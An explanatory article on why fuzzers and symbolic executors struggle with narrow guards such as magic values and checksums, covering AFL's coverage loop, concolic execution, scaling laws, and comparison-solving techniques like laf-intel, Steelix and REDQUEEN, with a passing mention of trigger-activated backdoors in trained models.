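# Magic values, checksums and deep program states: why automated testing misses rarely reached behaviour in programs and trained models

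## How do fuzzers and symbolic executors explore a program?

Automated software testing uses one program to search for inputs that make another misbehave. Its two best-known methods are fuzzing and symbolic execution. Fuzzing runs the target on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs and records the ones that make it crash or hang. Symbolic execution runs the target on symbols that stand for unknown values and uses logic to work out which inputs lead down each path through the code. Security testers rely on both because attackers can sometimes exploit a crash to break into a system.

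Fuzzers and symbolic executors both struggle with code that runs only when the input meets an exacting condition. For example, a file may have to begin with four specific letters, a stored checksum may have to match the data, or ten messages may have to arrive in a fixed order. Such a condition is called a guard, and it is narrow when very few inputs satisfy it. Code behind a narrow guard can sit untested in a product for years. It may contain an ordinary bug or a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour that somebody planted on purpose. A trained AI model can likewise have a behaviour that appears only when the input contains one particular trigger.

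### Branches and paths

A tester treats any input, whether it comes from an image file, a network packet or a keyboard, as a string of bytes. As the program reads those bytes, it reaches branches, points where an "if" or the end of a loop sends execution one way or another. The possible runs form a tree, with a fork at each branch and one path from the root to each leaf. The input determines which path the program takes. Changing a byte may send the program down a different path, or it may change only the values computed along the same path.

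Such trees grow quickly. Twenty independent "ifs" in a row give 2^20 paths, a little over a million, and a loop whose length depends on the input can give an unlimited number. But those twenty "ifs" have only forty outcomes, two each. A coverage-guided fuzzer records the outcomes and mostly ignores the paths, while a symbolic executor works path by path.

### The coverage-guided loop

Early fuzzers ignored the tree and fed random data to a program until it crashed. Fioraldi, Maier and colleagues (2022) trace this practice back more than 30 years in *LibAFL*. They call a fuzzer black-box if it takes no feedback from the target, and white-box if it uses the target's internal workings to search systematically. Grey-box fuzzers fall between the two, collecting little enough information during each run that the runs stay fast.

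The grey-box fuzzer that set the pattern is American Fuzzy Lop, or AFL. Michal Zalewski, then at Google, released it in November 2013, according to *Coverage Guided Fuzz Testing with AFL++* (2026), a University of Wisconsin teaching chapter. (The name belongs to a breed of rabbit.) The tester first compiles the target with a special compiler, which inserts a few instructions of recording code at every branch point, and supplies one or more starting inputs, the seeds. Then the fuzzer repeats five steps, often many thousands of times a minute:

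1. Pick a seed from the queue.
2. Mutate it, which means changing some of its bytes.
3. Run the program on the mutated input, with a time limit.
4. Compare the coverage map of this run with the record of all earlier runs.
5. If the map shows something new, add the input to the queue as a further seed. If not, discard it. Save any input that caused a new crash or hang.

The mutations in step 2 are crude and take no account of what the program does with the bytes. AFL starts with orderly edits, flipping one to four bits at each position in turn, adding or subtracting numbers up to 35, and overwriting bytes with values that often cause trouble, such as 0, −1 and the largest integer that fits. A stage named "havoc" then stacks random edits, deletes and duplicates chunks, and splices two seeds together. AFL++'s *Technical Details*, a description of the original AFL that now carries a warning about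 its age, calls the fuzzing steps "nominally blind". Only the decision in step 5 about what to keep guides the search.

That decision rests on the coverage map, an array of 65,536 one-byte counters. The compiler gives every basic block (a stretch of code with no branches inside it) a random number. Whenever execution passes from one block to the next, the recording code computes

index = current XOR (previous >> 1)

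and adds one to the counter at that index. XOR combines the two numbers bit by bit, and ">> 1" shifts the previous block's number one place to the right. Each counter thus stands for an edge, a step from one particular block to another. The shift is there because XOR gives the same result in either order, so that without it a step from A to B would land on the same counter as a step from B to A. When Zalewski (2014), in *implementation porn for the morbidly curious*, first set out the mechanism for AFL's users, the formula had no shift.

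Two edges can still share a counter by accident. This happens to about 7% of edges in a program with 10,000 branches and about 30% in one with 50,000. AFL uses a small map despite these collisions because checking the map then takes only microseconds.

AFL keeps an input whose run takes a new edge from one block of code to another. For example, suppose the first run goes A, B, C, D, E and the second goes A, B, C, A, E. The second takes two new edges, C to A and A to E, so AFL keeps its input. A third run that goes round A, B and C three times before moving on to D and E takes no new edges, and AFL would discard its input if it looked only at edges. But AFL also counts how often a run takes each edge, sorts the count into one of eight ranges (1, 2, 3, 4–7, 8–15, 16–31, 32–127, 128 and up), and treats a count in a new range as new behaviour. It therefore registers the three trips round the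 loop, but not the difference between 47 trips and 48. AFL cannot detect progress that changes neither the edges nor the ranges.

The AFL++ document reports a small experiment on how much feedback helps, using GNU patch, a program that applies lists of changes to text files. The fuzzer started from a dummy text file that exercised 156 basic blocks. Blind mutation reached 228 blocks, and its best input contained the first four bytes of a valid change list. The fuzzer reached 855 blocks with feedback on blocks alone, 1,452 with feedback on edges, and 1,765 with feedback on edges and counts together. With both, it built a change list with four separate parts. These results come from one program and one session, measured with the tool's own instrumentation. Feedback also made less difference when the fuzzer started from a better file. In a second test, which began from a valid change list and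 used only the orderly edits, blind mutation reached 1,101 blocks and AFL's full method reached 1,452.

AFL's successor is AFL++, an open-source fork. Fioraldi, Maier and colleagues built it because development of AFL had stopped and improvements were scattered across many incompatible versions (*AFL++*, 2020). AFL++ keeps the same loop but changes details within the steps. *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (2025) notes that AFL takes seeds from a circular queue, whereas AFL++ selects them by probability. A seed's probability depends partly on how often the fuzzer has already used it and how many other inputs gave the same coverage, so the fuzzer can spend more time on rarely taken paths. AFL++ also fixes a flaw in AFL's one-byte edge counters, which wrap to zero when they reach 256 and make a busy edge look as if it was never taken. In AFL++, the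 counters skip zero.

LibAFL, a Rust library from some of the same developers, splits the loop into components that a tester can replace individually. A scheduler picks the seed, a mutator changes it, an executor runs the target, an observer records the map and a feedback component determines whether the result is interesting. Replacing components is useful for targets such as operating-system kernels, where an input may be a sequence of system calls rather than a file.

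These tools are in everyday use. Shafique, Miller and Heymann (2026), in *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs*, used AFL++ and older black-box fuzzers to compare human-written and AI-generated versions of ten Linux utilities. *A Systematic Review of Integration and Reproducibility of Fuzzing Research into AFL++* (2026) measured AFL++ over the years of its development, using 645,000 CPU-hours, and found that some techniques brought isolated gains but overall progress in reaching new code had largely stalled. The same was true of two other fuzzers, LibAFL and Fuzzilli.

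### Symbolic and concolic execution

Symbolic execution goes back to the mid-1970s. Baldoni, Coppa and colleagues (2016), in *A Survey of Symbolic Execution Techniques*, describe the executor's state as three items: the next statement, a store that maps each variable to an expression over the unknown inputs, and a path condition. The path condition is a formula the inputs must satisfy for execution to have followed this path. It starts as "true". An assignment changes the store. A branch splits the state into two copies. One adds the branch's condition to its path condition, the other adds the negation, and the executor continues with both.

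A three-line program can illustrate this. Let a and b be two input bytes, each from 0 to 255.

```
t = 2*a + b
if t == 30:
    if a < b: crash()
```

The executor writes α and β for the unknown values of a and b. After line 1 the store holds t = 2α + β. Line 2 splits the state. On one side the path condition becomes 2α + β ≠ 30 and the program ends. On the other it becomes 2α + β = 30, and line 3 splits that side again. The path to the crash has the condition

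2α + β = 30 and α < β.

The next step is to find an input with a constraint solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a set of logical and arithmetic conditions, or shows that none exist. Here it might return α = 5, β = 20. The path condition holds for exactly those inputs that follow the path. *Concolic Testing in CLP* (2020) states the general rule that if an executor collected conditions c₁ to cₙ along a path, then any values that satisfy all of them make an ordinary run follow that path. Only ten of the 65,536 possible pairs of bytes reach the crash, so a random guess would succeed about once in 6,500 tries, whereas the solver works from the conditions themselves.

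It can also prove that no input reaches a crash, which no fuzzer can do. If line 3 tested "b > 40" instead of "a < b", the crash would need 2α + β = 30 with β above 40. That is impossible for non-negative numbers, and the solver can prove it. If a fuzzer never reached the crash, the tester would not know whether no input could reach it or the fuzzer had missed the right one.

Pure symbolic execution has to follow every fork, so the number of paths soon becomes unmanageable. It also halts at code the executor cannot analyze, such as an external library. Concolic (concrete plus symbolic) execution deals with both problems by following one real run at a time. Suppose the three-line program starts with a = 1 and b = 1. Then t is 3, the check on line 2 fails, and the executor records the condition 2α + β ≠ 30. It negates this condition and uses the solver to find values with 2α + β = 30, such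 as a = 12 and b = 6. The second run with these values passes line 2 but fails line 3, since 12 is not less than 6, and the recorded conditions are now 2α + β = 30 and α ≥ β. The executor negates the last condition and solves again, and the third run crashes. Finding the crash this way takes two solver calls, while random guessing would take thousands of runs.

The concrete run also helps when the program calls a function that the executor cannot track, because the function actually runs and execution continues with the number it returns. But if a later branch tests that number, the executor has no formula connecting it to the input, as Baldoni and colleagues show with a small example. The executor can negate the branch condition, but the solver cannot work out which input would satisfy the negated condition, so the executor can only try other inputs.

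Baldoni and colleagues report that symbolic tools have run around the clock in Microsoft's testing since 2008. They also report that, during the development of Windows 7, these tools found bugs that other methods had missed, which made up nearly 30% of all the bugs discovered by file fuzzing. Ognawala, Petrovska and Beckers (2017) write in *An Exploratory Survey of Hybrid Testing Techniques Involving Symbolic Execution and Fuzzing* that, within a reasonable time, fuzzing follows some paths to their full depth, while symbolic execution covers most branches close to the program's entry. Hybrid fuzzers combine the two, calling the solver for conditions that mutation fails to meet.

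### Checksums, hashes and signatures

Three kinds of computed value are common in guards. One is the checksum, a short value that a program computes from data and stores with it so that anyone can later detect a change by recomputing it. CRC-32, the 32-bit checksum used in ZIP and PNG files, protects only against accidental changes, because anyone can compute the correct value for altered data.

A hash function turns data of any length into a value of fixed length, called a hash. Cryptographic hash functions such as SHA-256, which produces a 256-bit hash, are also meant to be one-way, meaning that it is easy to compute the hash of a given input but infeasible to find an input that produces a given hash.

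A digital signature is a value that only the holder of a secret key can make and that anyone can check with the matching public key.

### A toy parser

The file parser below is invented, but its guards are types found in real software. It reads a file of exactly 32 bytes, numbered 0 to 31.

```
if bytes[0..3] != "DEMO": quit
if bytes[4..7] != CRC32(bytes[8..31]): quit

x = byte[8]
y = bytes[9..10]
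if 3*x + y == 1000: region_A()

if SHA256(bytes[11..26]) == STORED_HASH: region_B()

state = 0
for c in bytes[27..31]:
    state = TABLE[state][c]
if state == 5: region_C()
```

The word "DEMO" is a magic value, a fixed constant that an input must contain at a certain place to be accepted. The parser compares all four bytes in a single operation, so a file that begins "DEMX" gets no further than one that begins with four zeros. *BullsEye* (Ralli and Coppa, 2026) calls the chance that random mutation satisfies such a four-byte check negligible. The checksum comes next and covers everything from byte 8 to the end. A change to any one of those 24 bytes makes the stored value wrong, and the parser quits before it gets to the rest.

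A file that passes both checks reaches three independent guards. Region A can be reached only if x, a single byte, and y, a two-byte number from 0 to 65,535, satisfy one equation. Region B can be reached only if 16 input bytes have a SHA-256 hash equal to a constant stored in the program, which does not contain the 16 bytes themselves.

Region C becomes reachable after the parser reads five command bytes in one fixed order. The variable "state" holds the number of correct commands so far, and the parser updates it by looking up the current state and the next byte in a table. The right command adds one to the state, and any other byte resets it to 0. The loop always runs five times and has no "if" inside it. A file with the first four commands right therefore produces the same coverage map as a file with none right, because both follow the same edges the same number of times.

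## Why does coverage-guided fuzzing stall on a narrow condition?

A coverage-guided fuzzer keeps every input that reaches new code. This works well when many small branches lead to a piece of code, because each branch the fuzzer gets past leaves it with a better seed. A narrow condition has no such intermediate branches, so the fuzzer gets no better seed from an input that only partly satisfies it.

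### All-or-nothing feedback

The toy parser checks for "DEMO" in a single operation, so files that begin "ZZZZ", "DEZZ" and "DEMX" all produce the same coverage map. The fuzzer keeps the first one it tries, "ZZZZ", and discards the other two, even though changing one more byte of "DEMX" would have let it reach the rest of the parser. The next mutation starts again from "ZZZZ".

A single comparison succeeds only if all four letters are correct in the same run. If the parser instead checked the letters one at a time, a file beginning with "D" would reach the second check, which is a new edge, so the fuzzer would keep the file and try to find the "E" next. Each letter would take 256 tries on average, and the whole word about 1,000. This is why some fuzzers split comparisons into single-byte checks before they test a program.

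### The arithmetic of blind guessing

Four random bytes match a given four-byte constant with probability 1/256^4, or 2^-32. If a single run succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n runs is

1 − (1 − p)^n

and the average number of runs before the first success is 1/p. For four bytes that is about 4.3 billion runs, which take five days at 10,000 runs a second. After those five days the fuzzer has a 63% chance of having found the constant, and it needs about fifteen days to reach 95%. Every further byte multiplies the time by 256.

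| Length of the constant | Average number of runs | Time at 10,000 runs a second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 byte | 256 | 0.03 seconds |
| 2 bytes | 65,536 | 7 seconds |
| 3 bytes | 16.8 million | 28 minutes |
| 4 bytes | 4.3 billion | 5 days |
| 6 bytes | 2.8 × 10^14 | 890 years |
| 8 bytes | 1.8 × 10^19 | 58 million years |

These figures underestimate the time a fuzzer needs, because many programs run far more slowly than 10,000 times a second and the table assumes that every mutation rewrites exactly the right bytes. A fuzzer has no information about which bytes those are. If it overwrote four neighbouring bytes at a random position in the toy parser's 32-byte file, there would be 29 possible positions, and the five days would become 144. In a 1,000-byte file, the search would take more than 13 years.

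A good seed can remove the need to guess a magic value. If a tester starts from a real PNG image, every mutated copy keeps the constant at the start of the file unless the mutation changes those bytes.

The total number of bytes matters less than how many of them the program checks at once. *TEPHRA*, by Sarafov, Markvica and Brunthaler, generates small programs that each contain one obstacle. One example reads four two-byte numbers and tests them in four nested "ifs". The first number must be 38951, the second 13747, and so on. An input has to get eight bytes right to reach the end, but each "if" it passes counts as new coverage. By the arithmetic above, the fuzzer needs about 4 × 65,536 runs, or 26 seconds, to pass all four, compared with 58 million years if the program checked all eight bytes in a single comparison.

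Sarafov and colleagues ran 31 current fuzzers on 26 kinds of obstacle, with at least 60 runs for each and 37.4 CPU-years in total. All the fuzzers had trouble with some obstacles, including comparisons of character strings and of floating-point numbers (numbers with a fractional part). A single construct that a fuzzer handled badly could lower its overall performance. Sarafov and colleagues also describe two nested floating-point comparisons in ImageMagick, a widely used image-processing program, that stop every fuzzer used by OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for continuously fuzzing open-source software.

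A fuzzer also cannot determine in advance whether getting past a guard will help it find a bug. *A Feature-Oriented Corpus for Understanding, Evaluating and Improving Fuzz Testing* (Zhu, Feng and colleagues, 2019) gives a short program with two magic values. The first, "MAGIC", leads to a harmless message, so time spent matching it does not help the fuzzer reach the bug behind the second, "BYTE".

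### Why a checksum is worse

Suppose the fuzzer starts from a valid file for the toy parser and has to reach region A, where x and y must satisfy 3x + y = 1000. Of the 16.8 million combinations of x and y, 256 satisfy this equation, or one in 65,536. Without the checksum, the fuzzer would find a match by guessing in about seven seconds.

But the checksum covers both numbers, so a mutation that changes nothing else always fails. To pass, it must also write the correct new checksum into bytes 4 to 7. If the fuzzer guesses those four bytes at random, the chance of success in one run is 2^-16 × 2^-32 = 2^-48, and the time needed rises from seven seconds to 890 years.

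The fuzzer has to guess "DEMO" only once, because it keeps the file that gets through and builds all later mutations on it. But each useful change to the body requires a different checksum, so the fuzzer has to repeat the five-day guess for every new body it tests. Almost all runs exit at the checksum check and add nothing to the coverage map, even if x and y were right. Testers therefore usually switch the check off or have a tool repair the checksum after each mutation.

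A checksum guard is narrow when its stored value is long, regardless of how difficult the calculation is. Zhu and colleagues describe a checksum as a more complicated magic value. Their example is a function that accepts seven numbers if their sum leaves remainder 3 when divided by 8, a condition that a blind fuzzer would satisfy about once in eight tries.

### The rising cost of new discoveries

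A thousand machines would cut the five days for a four-byte constant to about seven minutes, but even a million machines would need 58 years for an eight-byte constant.

Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, found this kind of exponential growth in fuzzing effort across whole programs. They fuzzed almost 300 open-source programs for more than four CPU-years in total. Of these, 263 came from OSS-Fuzz and 25 from a Google test suite in which every program contains at least one known vulnerability. They ran LibFuzzer, a coverage-guided fuzzer that calls library functions directly, on both groups for six hours at a time. They ran AFL on six further programs for four days each, and on one of them for 90 days.

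They simulated the additional machines. Their analysis treats a machine as a rate of inputs per minute, so they took the logs of real runs and divided all the times by 2, 4, 8 and so on. A discovery that took 64 minutes on one machine counts as taking one minute on 64 machines.

By this calculation, adding machines easily speeds up finding the same bugs. With 512 machines, the time needed to expose as many of the test suite's vulnerabilities fell from 5 hours 40 minutes to less than one minute, but this result comes directly from dividing the times by 512, so it is hardly an independent finding.

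Each doubling of the number of machines added roughly the same number of new vulnerabilities within a fixed time, so finding each additional one required multiplying the number of machines. A linear fit to the number of doublings explained 97% to 99% of the variation in vulnerabilities found in the test suite and more than 99% of the variation in edges covered in the OSS-Fuzz programs. With AFL, adding machines sometimes helped even less. On Wireshark, a program for inspecting network traffic, 64 machines filled no more of the coverage map in 45 minutes than eight did.

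Böhme and Falk explain this by applying the formula for repeated guessing to many targets at once. Suppose a random input triggers one bug with probability one in a million, the next with one in two million, the next with one in four million, and so on. A fuzzer can expect to need about a million runs to find the first bug, two million for the second and four million for the third, so each doubling of its speed lets it find about one more bug in the same time. Böhme and Falk simulated up to 1,000 such targets and got curves much like the measured ones.

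The argument depends on that spread of probabilities, which Böhme and Falk infer from the shape of their measured curves. They point out that the law would not hold if all the remaining bugs were equally likely or only one were left. They also assume that machines share new seeds instantly and without overhead, which makes their estimates optimistic. In a preliminary test, 32 coverage-guided fuzzers that did not share seeds scaled little better than 32 black-box ones. They removed the OSS-Fuzz projects' own starting files because discovery with those files had often practically stopped within minutes, so their OSS-Fuzz curves describe fuzzing from scratch.

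The law also assumes that the fuzzer stays the same, but a different fuzzer may have a much higher chance of meeting the condition on each run. Splitting the comparison with "DEMO" into four single-byte comparisons cuts the average from 4.3 billion runs to about 1,000. Getting the same speed-up from hardware would take about four million times as many machines.

### How coverage grows and flattens

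If each new piece of coverage takes about twice as long as the one before, coverage rises steeply at first and then looks almost flat. *Beyond the Coverage Plateau* (Gao, Pham and colleagues, 2023) shows such curves for libpng, the standard library for reading PNG images, from a fuzzing competition with 23-hour trials. Most of the fuzzers levelled off within 14 hours. On FuzzBench, a widely used benchmark for fuzzers, Gao and colleagues put the typical plateau at around 12 hours. The exact height of such curves may be unreliable, because *The Things That Count* (Holl, Weiß and Borgolte, 2026) found problems at every stage of FuzzBench's coverage analysis.

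Unlike competition trials, which last a day, OSS-Fuzz tests the same projects for years. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (Shirai, Nourry and colleagues, 2025) studied about 1.12 million OSS-Fuzz sessions in 878 projects. The sessions are short, and nearly all the projects have one a day. Fuzzing found a bug in 36% of projects in the first session and 20% in the second. By the 26th session the figure had dropped below 5%, and it then settled at a median of about 2%.

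Median coverage across projects rose fastest in the first 200 sessions and kept rising more slowly after that. Its correlation with the number of sessions was 0.962. Within individual projects, however, the median correlation was 0.006, so in a typical project the percentage covered showed almost no consistent change as fuzzing continued. Both figures can be right because the set of projects changes as the number of sessions increases. All 878 projects had a first session, but only about 100 remained at the end of the analysis, after more than 2,000 sessions. Some of the rise may therefore come from differences between long-standing projects and newer ones.

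The programs also change while OSS-Fuzz tests them. In the encryption library mbedtls, the fuzzers executed nearly the same number of lines throughout 2,247 coverage reports, but the library grew, so the percentage of lines covered fell steadily, with a correlation of −0.99. Code changes may also explain why bugs still turn up after thousands of sessions. Shirai and colleagues cite an earlier finding that 77% of the bugs OSS-Fuzz detects come from recent code changes, so a late discovery need not mean that the fuzzers met a condition that had long blocked them. Coverage did not change in 61% of the sessions that found no bug.

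When a fuzzer's coverage stops growing, statistical methods can estimate how much reachable code it has yet to execute. They use how often rare events have occurred so far, much as ecologists estimate the number of unseen species. But a coverage-guided fuzzer changes what it samples whenever it keeps a new seed, and Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues (2026) write in *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing* that the resulting bias prevents accurate estimates. Fioraldi (2020) also notes in *Program State Abstraction for Feedback-Driven Fuzz Testing using Likely Invariants* that a fuzzer can execute every line and still never reach the combination of program states that causes a bug.

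### Narrow guards, unreachable code and poor harnesses

Code can stay uncovered for reasons other than narrow guards. Sometimes no input can reach it. Often the cause is the harness, the small program that passes the fuzzer's bytes to a library's functions. If the harness never calls a function, or always calls it with the same settings, the fuzzer may never test the code that depends on that call or on other settings, however long it runs.

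Gao and colleagues examined 34 places where fuzzing had stopped in libpng and igraph, a library for analyzing networks. In 21 of them, the condition did not depend on the fuzzer's input. Faults in the harness caused most of these. One igraph harness, for example, tested an algorithm only on graphs whose edges have a direction, so the code for undirected graphs never ran. Two places in igraph were truly unreachable. Only three clearly depended on the input, and these needed extreme values, such as a graph with more edges than the library allows. The remaining places included memory failures, which either the input or the system can cause, and false alarms where another harness had already covered the code.

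To find such places, Gao and colleagues used Fuzz Introspector, a tool that compares the code a harness could reach, judging by the source, with the code that the saved inputs executed. It lists the branches that keep the most code from being reached. The next step is to check whether the input affects the branch at all. For libpng, they used taint tracking, which labels the input bytes and follows their influence through the running program. If no label reaches the condition, mutating the input should not change the outcome, although taint trackers sometimes miss an influence or report a false one. The developer then traces the condition back through the source to find where its value comes from.

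One function in libpng never ran on any of the inputs saved from more than six years of fuzzing, because a check before it always returned zero. Gao and colleagues traced the zero to the harness, which never configured the library to accept unknown types of data block. They wrote a new harness that did, and the fuzzer got past the check.

When the condition does depend on the input, according to Sarafov and colleagues, developers typically restart the fuzzer with a different seed, describe the input format in a grammar or add hints to the source code, and they may have to repeat this at the next obstacle.

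None of the 34 places was a comparison with a magic value. Gao and colleagues suggest that current fuzzers may handle such comparisons well, but they give two reasons for caution. Fuzz Introspector lists only the top 12 places for each harness, so narrow conditions may appear in the list once developers have removed those. It also counts code as covered if one of the original seeds reaches it, even if the fuzzer could never have produced the required constant itself.

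## How does a fuzzer find a magic value by watching comparisons?

Current fuzzers get past many magic values because they use comparisons as well as coverage to guide their search. When the toy parser checks a file that begins "ZZZZ", it compares two operands, "ZZZZ" and "DEMO". A fuzzer can treat a partial match between the operands as progress, or copy "DEMO" into the input.

### Splitting the comparison into bytes

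In August 2016 a developer with the nickname laf-intel announced a way of making partial matches visible to AFL, in *Circumventing Fuzzing Roadblocks with Compiler Transformations* (2016). The fuzzer stays the same, but the compiler changes the target. It turns each comparison of several bytes into a chain of one-byte comparisons, so the toy parser's check for "DEMO" becomes

```
if byte[0] != 'D': quit
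if byte[1] != 'E': quit
if byte[2] != 'M': quit
if byte[3] != 'O': quit
```

The parser accepts the same files as before, but each correct letter now counts as new coverage. The fuzzer can therefore find the whole word in about 4 × 256 runs instead of 4.3 billion, if it always changes the right byte.

AFL has no information about which byte to change, though. If it overwrites one random byte of the 32-byte file in each run, the chance of getting the next letter is one in 32 × 256, and the whole word takes about 33,000 runs. In a file of 1,000 bytes it takes about a million runs, or 100 seconds at 10,000 runs a second. This is far less than the 13 years for the unsplit comparison, but a large program has thousands of comparisons, and the fuzzer has to divide its time between many seeds.

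AFL++ includes laf-intel's method as an option. As AFL++'s *laf-intel instrumentation* explains, the compiler can also split "switch" statements, which choose between many constants, and calls to functions that compare strings or blocks of memory. It splits "greater than" and "less than" tests too. For example, a two-byte number is greater than 1000 if its high byte is greater than 3, or if its high byte equals 3 and its low byte is greater than 232. After the split, an input that gets the high byte right already counts as new coverage.

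The method needs the target's source code, and it adds many branches. Li, Chen and colleagues (2017) found in *Steelix* that it left the Linux utility `who` with 99,866 places to record, more than the 65,536 counters in AFL's map. With so many edges sharing counters, AFL could no longer reliably detect new ones.

Their own fuzzer, Steelix, works on compiled programs without source code. It leaves the comparisons whole and adds code that counts how many bytes in a row match, starting from the first byte or from the last. A four-byte comparison has 16 combinations of matching and non-matching bytes, but Steelix records only five levels of progress, from zero matching bytes to four. For n bytes, this cuts the number of states from 2^n to n + 1 and saves space in the map. However, Steelix misses some partial matches. A file that begins "ZEMZ" has two correct letters but is recorded as no progress,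 because its first and last letters are both wrong.

Steelix also uses each success to decide where to mutate next. Suppose an ordinary mutation changes the toy file's first byte from "Z" to "D". Steelix keeps the file, records the position, and tries the 256 possible values of the neighbouring byte until it gets "DEZZ". Having made progress from left to right, it continues with the third byte and then the fourth. After the first letter, it needs at most 3 × 256 = 768 runs, however long the file is. If a comparison uses bytes scattered across the file, changing the neighbouring bytes doesn't produce further matches, and Steelix goes back to ordinary mutation.

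Li and colleagues tested Steelix on LAVA-M, a benchmark of four Linux utilities (base64, md5sum, uniq and who) with 2,265 listed bugs that a program inserted. Many of these bugs trigger only when the input contains a magic value. One requires the bytes "las!" at position 56. In five hours, Steelix found 272 bugs, AFL with laf-intel found 54, and a version of AFL for compiled programs found none. The search of neighbouring bytes directly found 125 of Steelix's 272 bugs.

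On uniq, however, laf-intel found 24 bugs and Steelix only seven. Li and colleagues attribute this to speed. The compiler builds laf-intel's extra checks into the program, whereas Steelix inserts its recording code into an already compiled program, which makes each run slower. AFL with laf-intel completed 32.6 million runs in the five hours, while Steelix completed 4.5 million.

With a good seed, the AFL version can find a bug as quickly as Steelix. One program in the tests, from a hacking contest for computers held by the US defence research agency DARPA, has a bug that an input can reach only by selecting a mode named "encode". When the seed already selected this mode, both fuzzers found the bug in about eight minutes. When it did not, Steelix took about ten minutes, while the AFL version could hardly find the bug in three hours.

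### Supplying the constant in a dictionary

A tester who knows the constant can give it to the fuzzer in a dictionary, a list of strings that the fuzzer inserts into its inputs at random positions. If "DEMO" is the only entry and the fuzzer writes it over four neighbouring bytes of the toy file, there are 29 possible positions, so hitting the right one takes 29 runs on average. With 100 entries, it takes 2,900.

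AFL++ comes with dictionaries for common file formats. Its compilers can also collect constants from the source code. The tester can also gather them in a separate run of the program or write the list by hand. A dictionary does not show where in the input a constant belongs, or which constants matter on the path the current seed takes. It also leaves out any value that the program computes only while running.

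### Copying the wanted value into the input

In *REDQUEEN* (2019), Aschermann, Schumilo and colleagues describe a fuzzer that gets the magic value from the running program. It relies on input-to-state correspondence, their term for the fact that programs often use parts of the input almost unchanged in comparisons. If one operand of a comparison also occurs in the input, those bytes probably control the comparison. The fuzzer replaces them with the other operand and runs the program to see whether this leads to new code, so a wrong guess wastes only one run.

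Suppose the toy parser's seed begins "WXYZ", followed by 28 other bytes. REDQUEEN first runs the parser once, stops at each comparison and records both operands in a trace. Most current processors store the lowest byte of a number first, so when the parser loads the four letters as a single number, they appear in reverse order if the number is written from highest byte to lowest. The trace contains "ZYXW" and "OMED".

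The trace does not show whether the parser tests for "equal", "less than" or "greater than", so REDQUEEN next adds two variations to try, the wanted value plus one and minus one, here "OMEE" and "OMEC". The check for "DEMO" does not need these variations, but a test for "greater than 1000" would reject 1000 and accept 1001. Aschermann and colleagues also found that values just beside a limit are more likely to trigger off-by-one bugs.

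REDQUEEN then converts the operands into the forms they might have in the file. Here it must reverse the bytes, which turns "ZYXW" into "WXYZ" and the three candidates into "DEMO", "EEMO" and "CEMO". Aschermann and colleagues call such conversions encodings. Another encoding removes leading zeros, because a program may load a two-byte field into an eight-byte register before comparing it. Another handles numbers written as text. If a program reads the characters "250" and compares the number 250 with 1000, REDQUEEN searches the file for "250" and replaces it with "1000".

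Finally, REDQUEEN searches the file for "WXYZ", finds it at position 0 and produces one new file for each of the three candidates. The file that begins "DEMO" passes the check and reaches new code, so the fuzzer keeps it. Finding the magic value took three runs after the trace. The new file then fails the checksum test, which REDQUEEN handles by temporarily changing the program.

The search works less well if the file is repetitive. In a seed of 32 "Z"s, the pattern "ZZZZ" occurs at 29 positions, and each would need three runs. Aschermann and colleagues give the worse example of a disk image for the Linux file system ext4. The smallest valid image is 64 kilobytes, mostly zeros, so an operand of zero matches at more than 60,000 positions.

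REDQUEEN therefore makes a second copy of the seed with as many random bytes as possible, a step called colorization. It fills the whole file with random bytes and checks whether the program still takes the same path. If not, it restores the original bytes, divides the range in half and tries each half. This usually takes a few hundred runs, and REDQUEEN stops after 1,000.

The seed of 32 "Z"s needs only one such run, since a random file fails the check for "DEMO" just as the seed did. If the random copy begins with "QKTV", its trace shows "QKTV" as the operand, and that pattern almost certainly occurs only at position 0. REDQUEEN tries a replacement only at positions where each file contains the operand from its own trace, which leaves one position out of 29.

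A file that already begins with "DEMO" but has a wrong checksum takes more runs, because random bytes at the start would change the program's path. REDQUEEN keeps halving the range that contains "DEMO" until it has tested each of the four letters separately. After 13 runs, 28 of the 32 bytes are random and "DEMO" is unchanged.

String comparisons need slightly different treatment because the program passes the comparison function two addresses instead of the strings themselves. Whenever a function receives two addresses, REDQUEEN reads the first 128 bytes at each and treats them as possible operands. It also adds promising strings to a dictionary for the current seed, which the fuzzer uses during random mutation. The dictionary helped with objdump, a program that displays the contents of compiled files. Objdump looks up file sections by name in a hash table, so there was no direct comparison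 to solve, but REDQUEEN recorded the name as an argument of the lookup function, and random mutation later put it in the right place.

Tracing slows the program, often by a factor of 50 or more, but REDQUEEN does it only once for each new seed. The millions of ordinary executions that follow run at almost full speed.

### How well REDQUEEN performed

Aschermann and colleagues ran REDQUEEN on each LAVA-M program five times, for five hours each time. The table compares its results with those of other tools after five hours. VUzzer and Angora use taint tracking to find the input bytes that affect a comparison. A number after a plus sign is the number of additional bugs found that the benchmark's creators had left off their list because they thought no input could reach them.

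| Program | Listed bugs | AFL with laf-intel | Steelix | VUzzer | Angora | REDQUEEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| uniq | 28 | 24 | 7 | 27 | 28 + 1 | 28 + 1 |
| base64 | 44 | 28 | 43 | 17 | 44 + 4 | 44 + 4 |
| md5sum | 57 | 0 | 28 | 1 | 57 | 57 + 4 |
| who | 2,136 | 2 | 194 | 50 | 1,443 + 98 | 2,134 + 328 |

REDQUEEN missed only two of the 2,265 listed bugs and found 337 unlisted ones, which one of LAVA-M's creators confirmed. The median run had five hours but passed the listed number of bugs in less than five minutes on base64 and who, 15 minutes on uniq and 25 on md5sum. REDQUEEN did almost as well from a seed of arbitrary printable characters as from the beginning of the benchmark's own seeds.

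The comparison with the other tools is only approximate, because Aschermann and colleagues took the competing figures from earlier papers, whose experiments ran on different machines. They also caution that the LAVA-M bugs are artificial and do not represent real vulnerabilities. So many of these bugs lie behind the kind of comparison REDQUEEN solves that its near-perfect score mostly measures that ability.

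Aschermann and colleagues also tested REDQUEEN on 54 programs from DARPA's contest. It crashed 31, and VUzzer crashed 25. After they added mutations for text-based programs and ran REDQUEEN on four processor cores for two hours, it crashed 40. VUzzer still crashed five programs that REDQUEEN could not.

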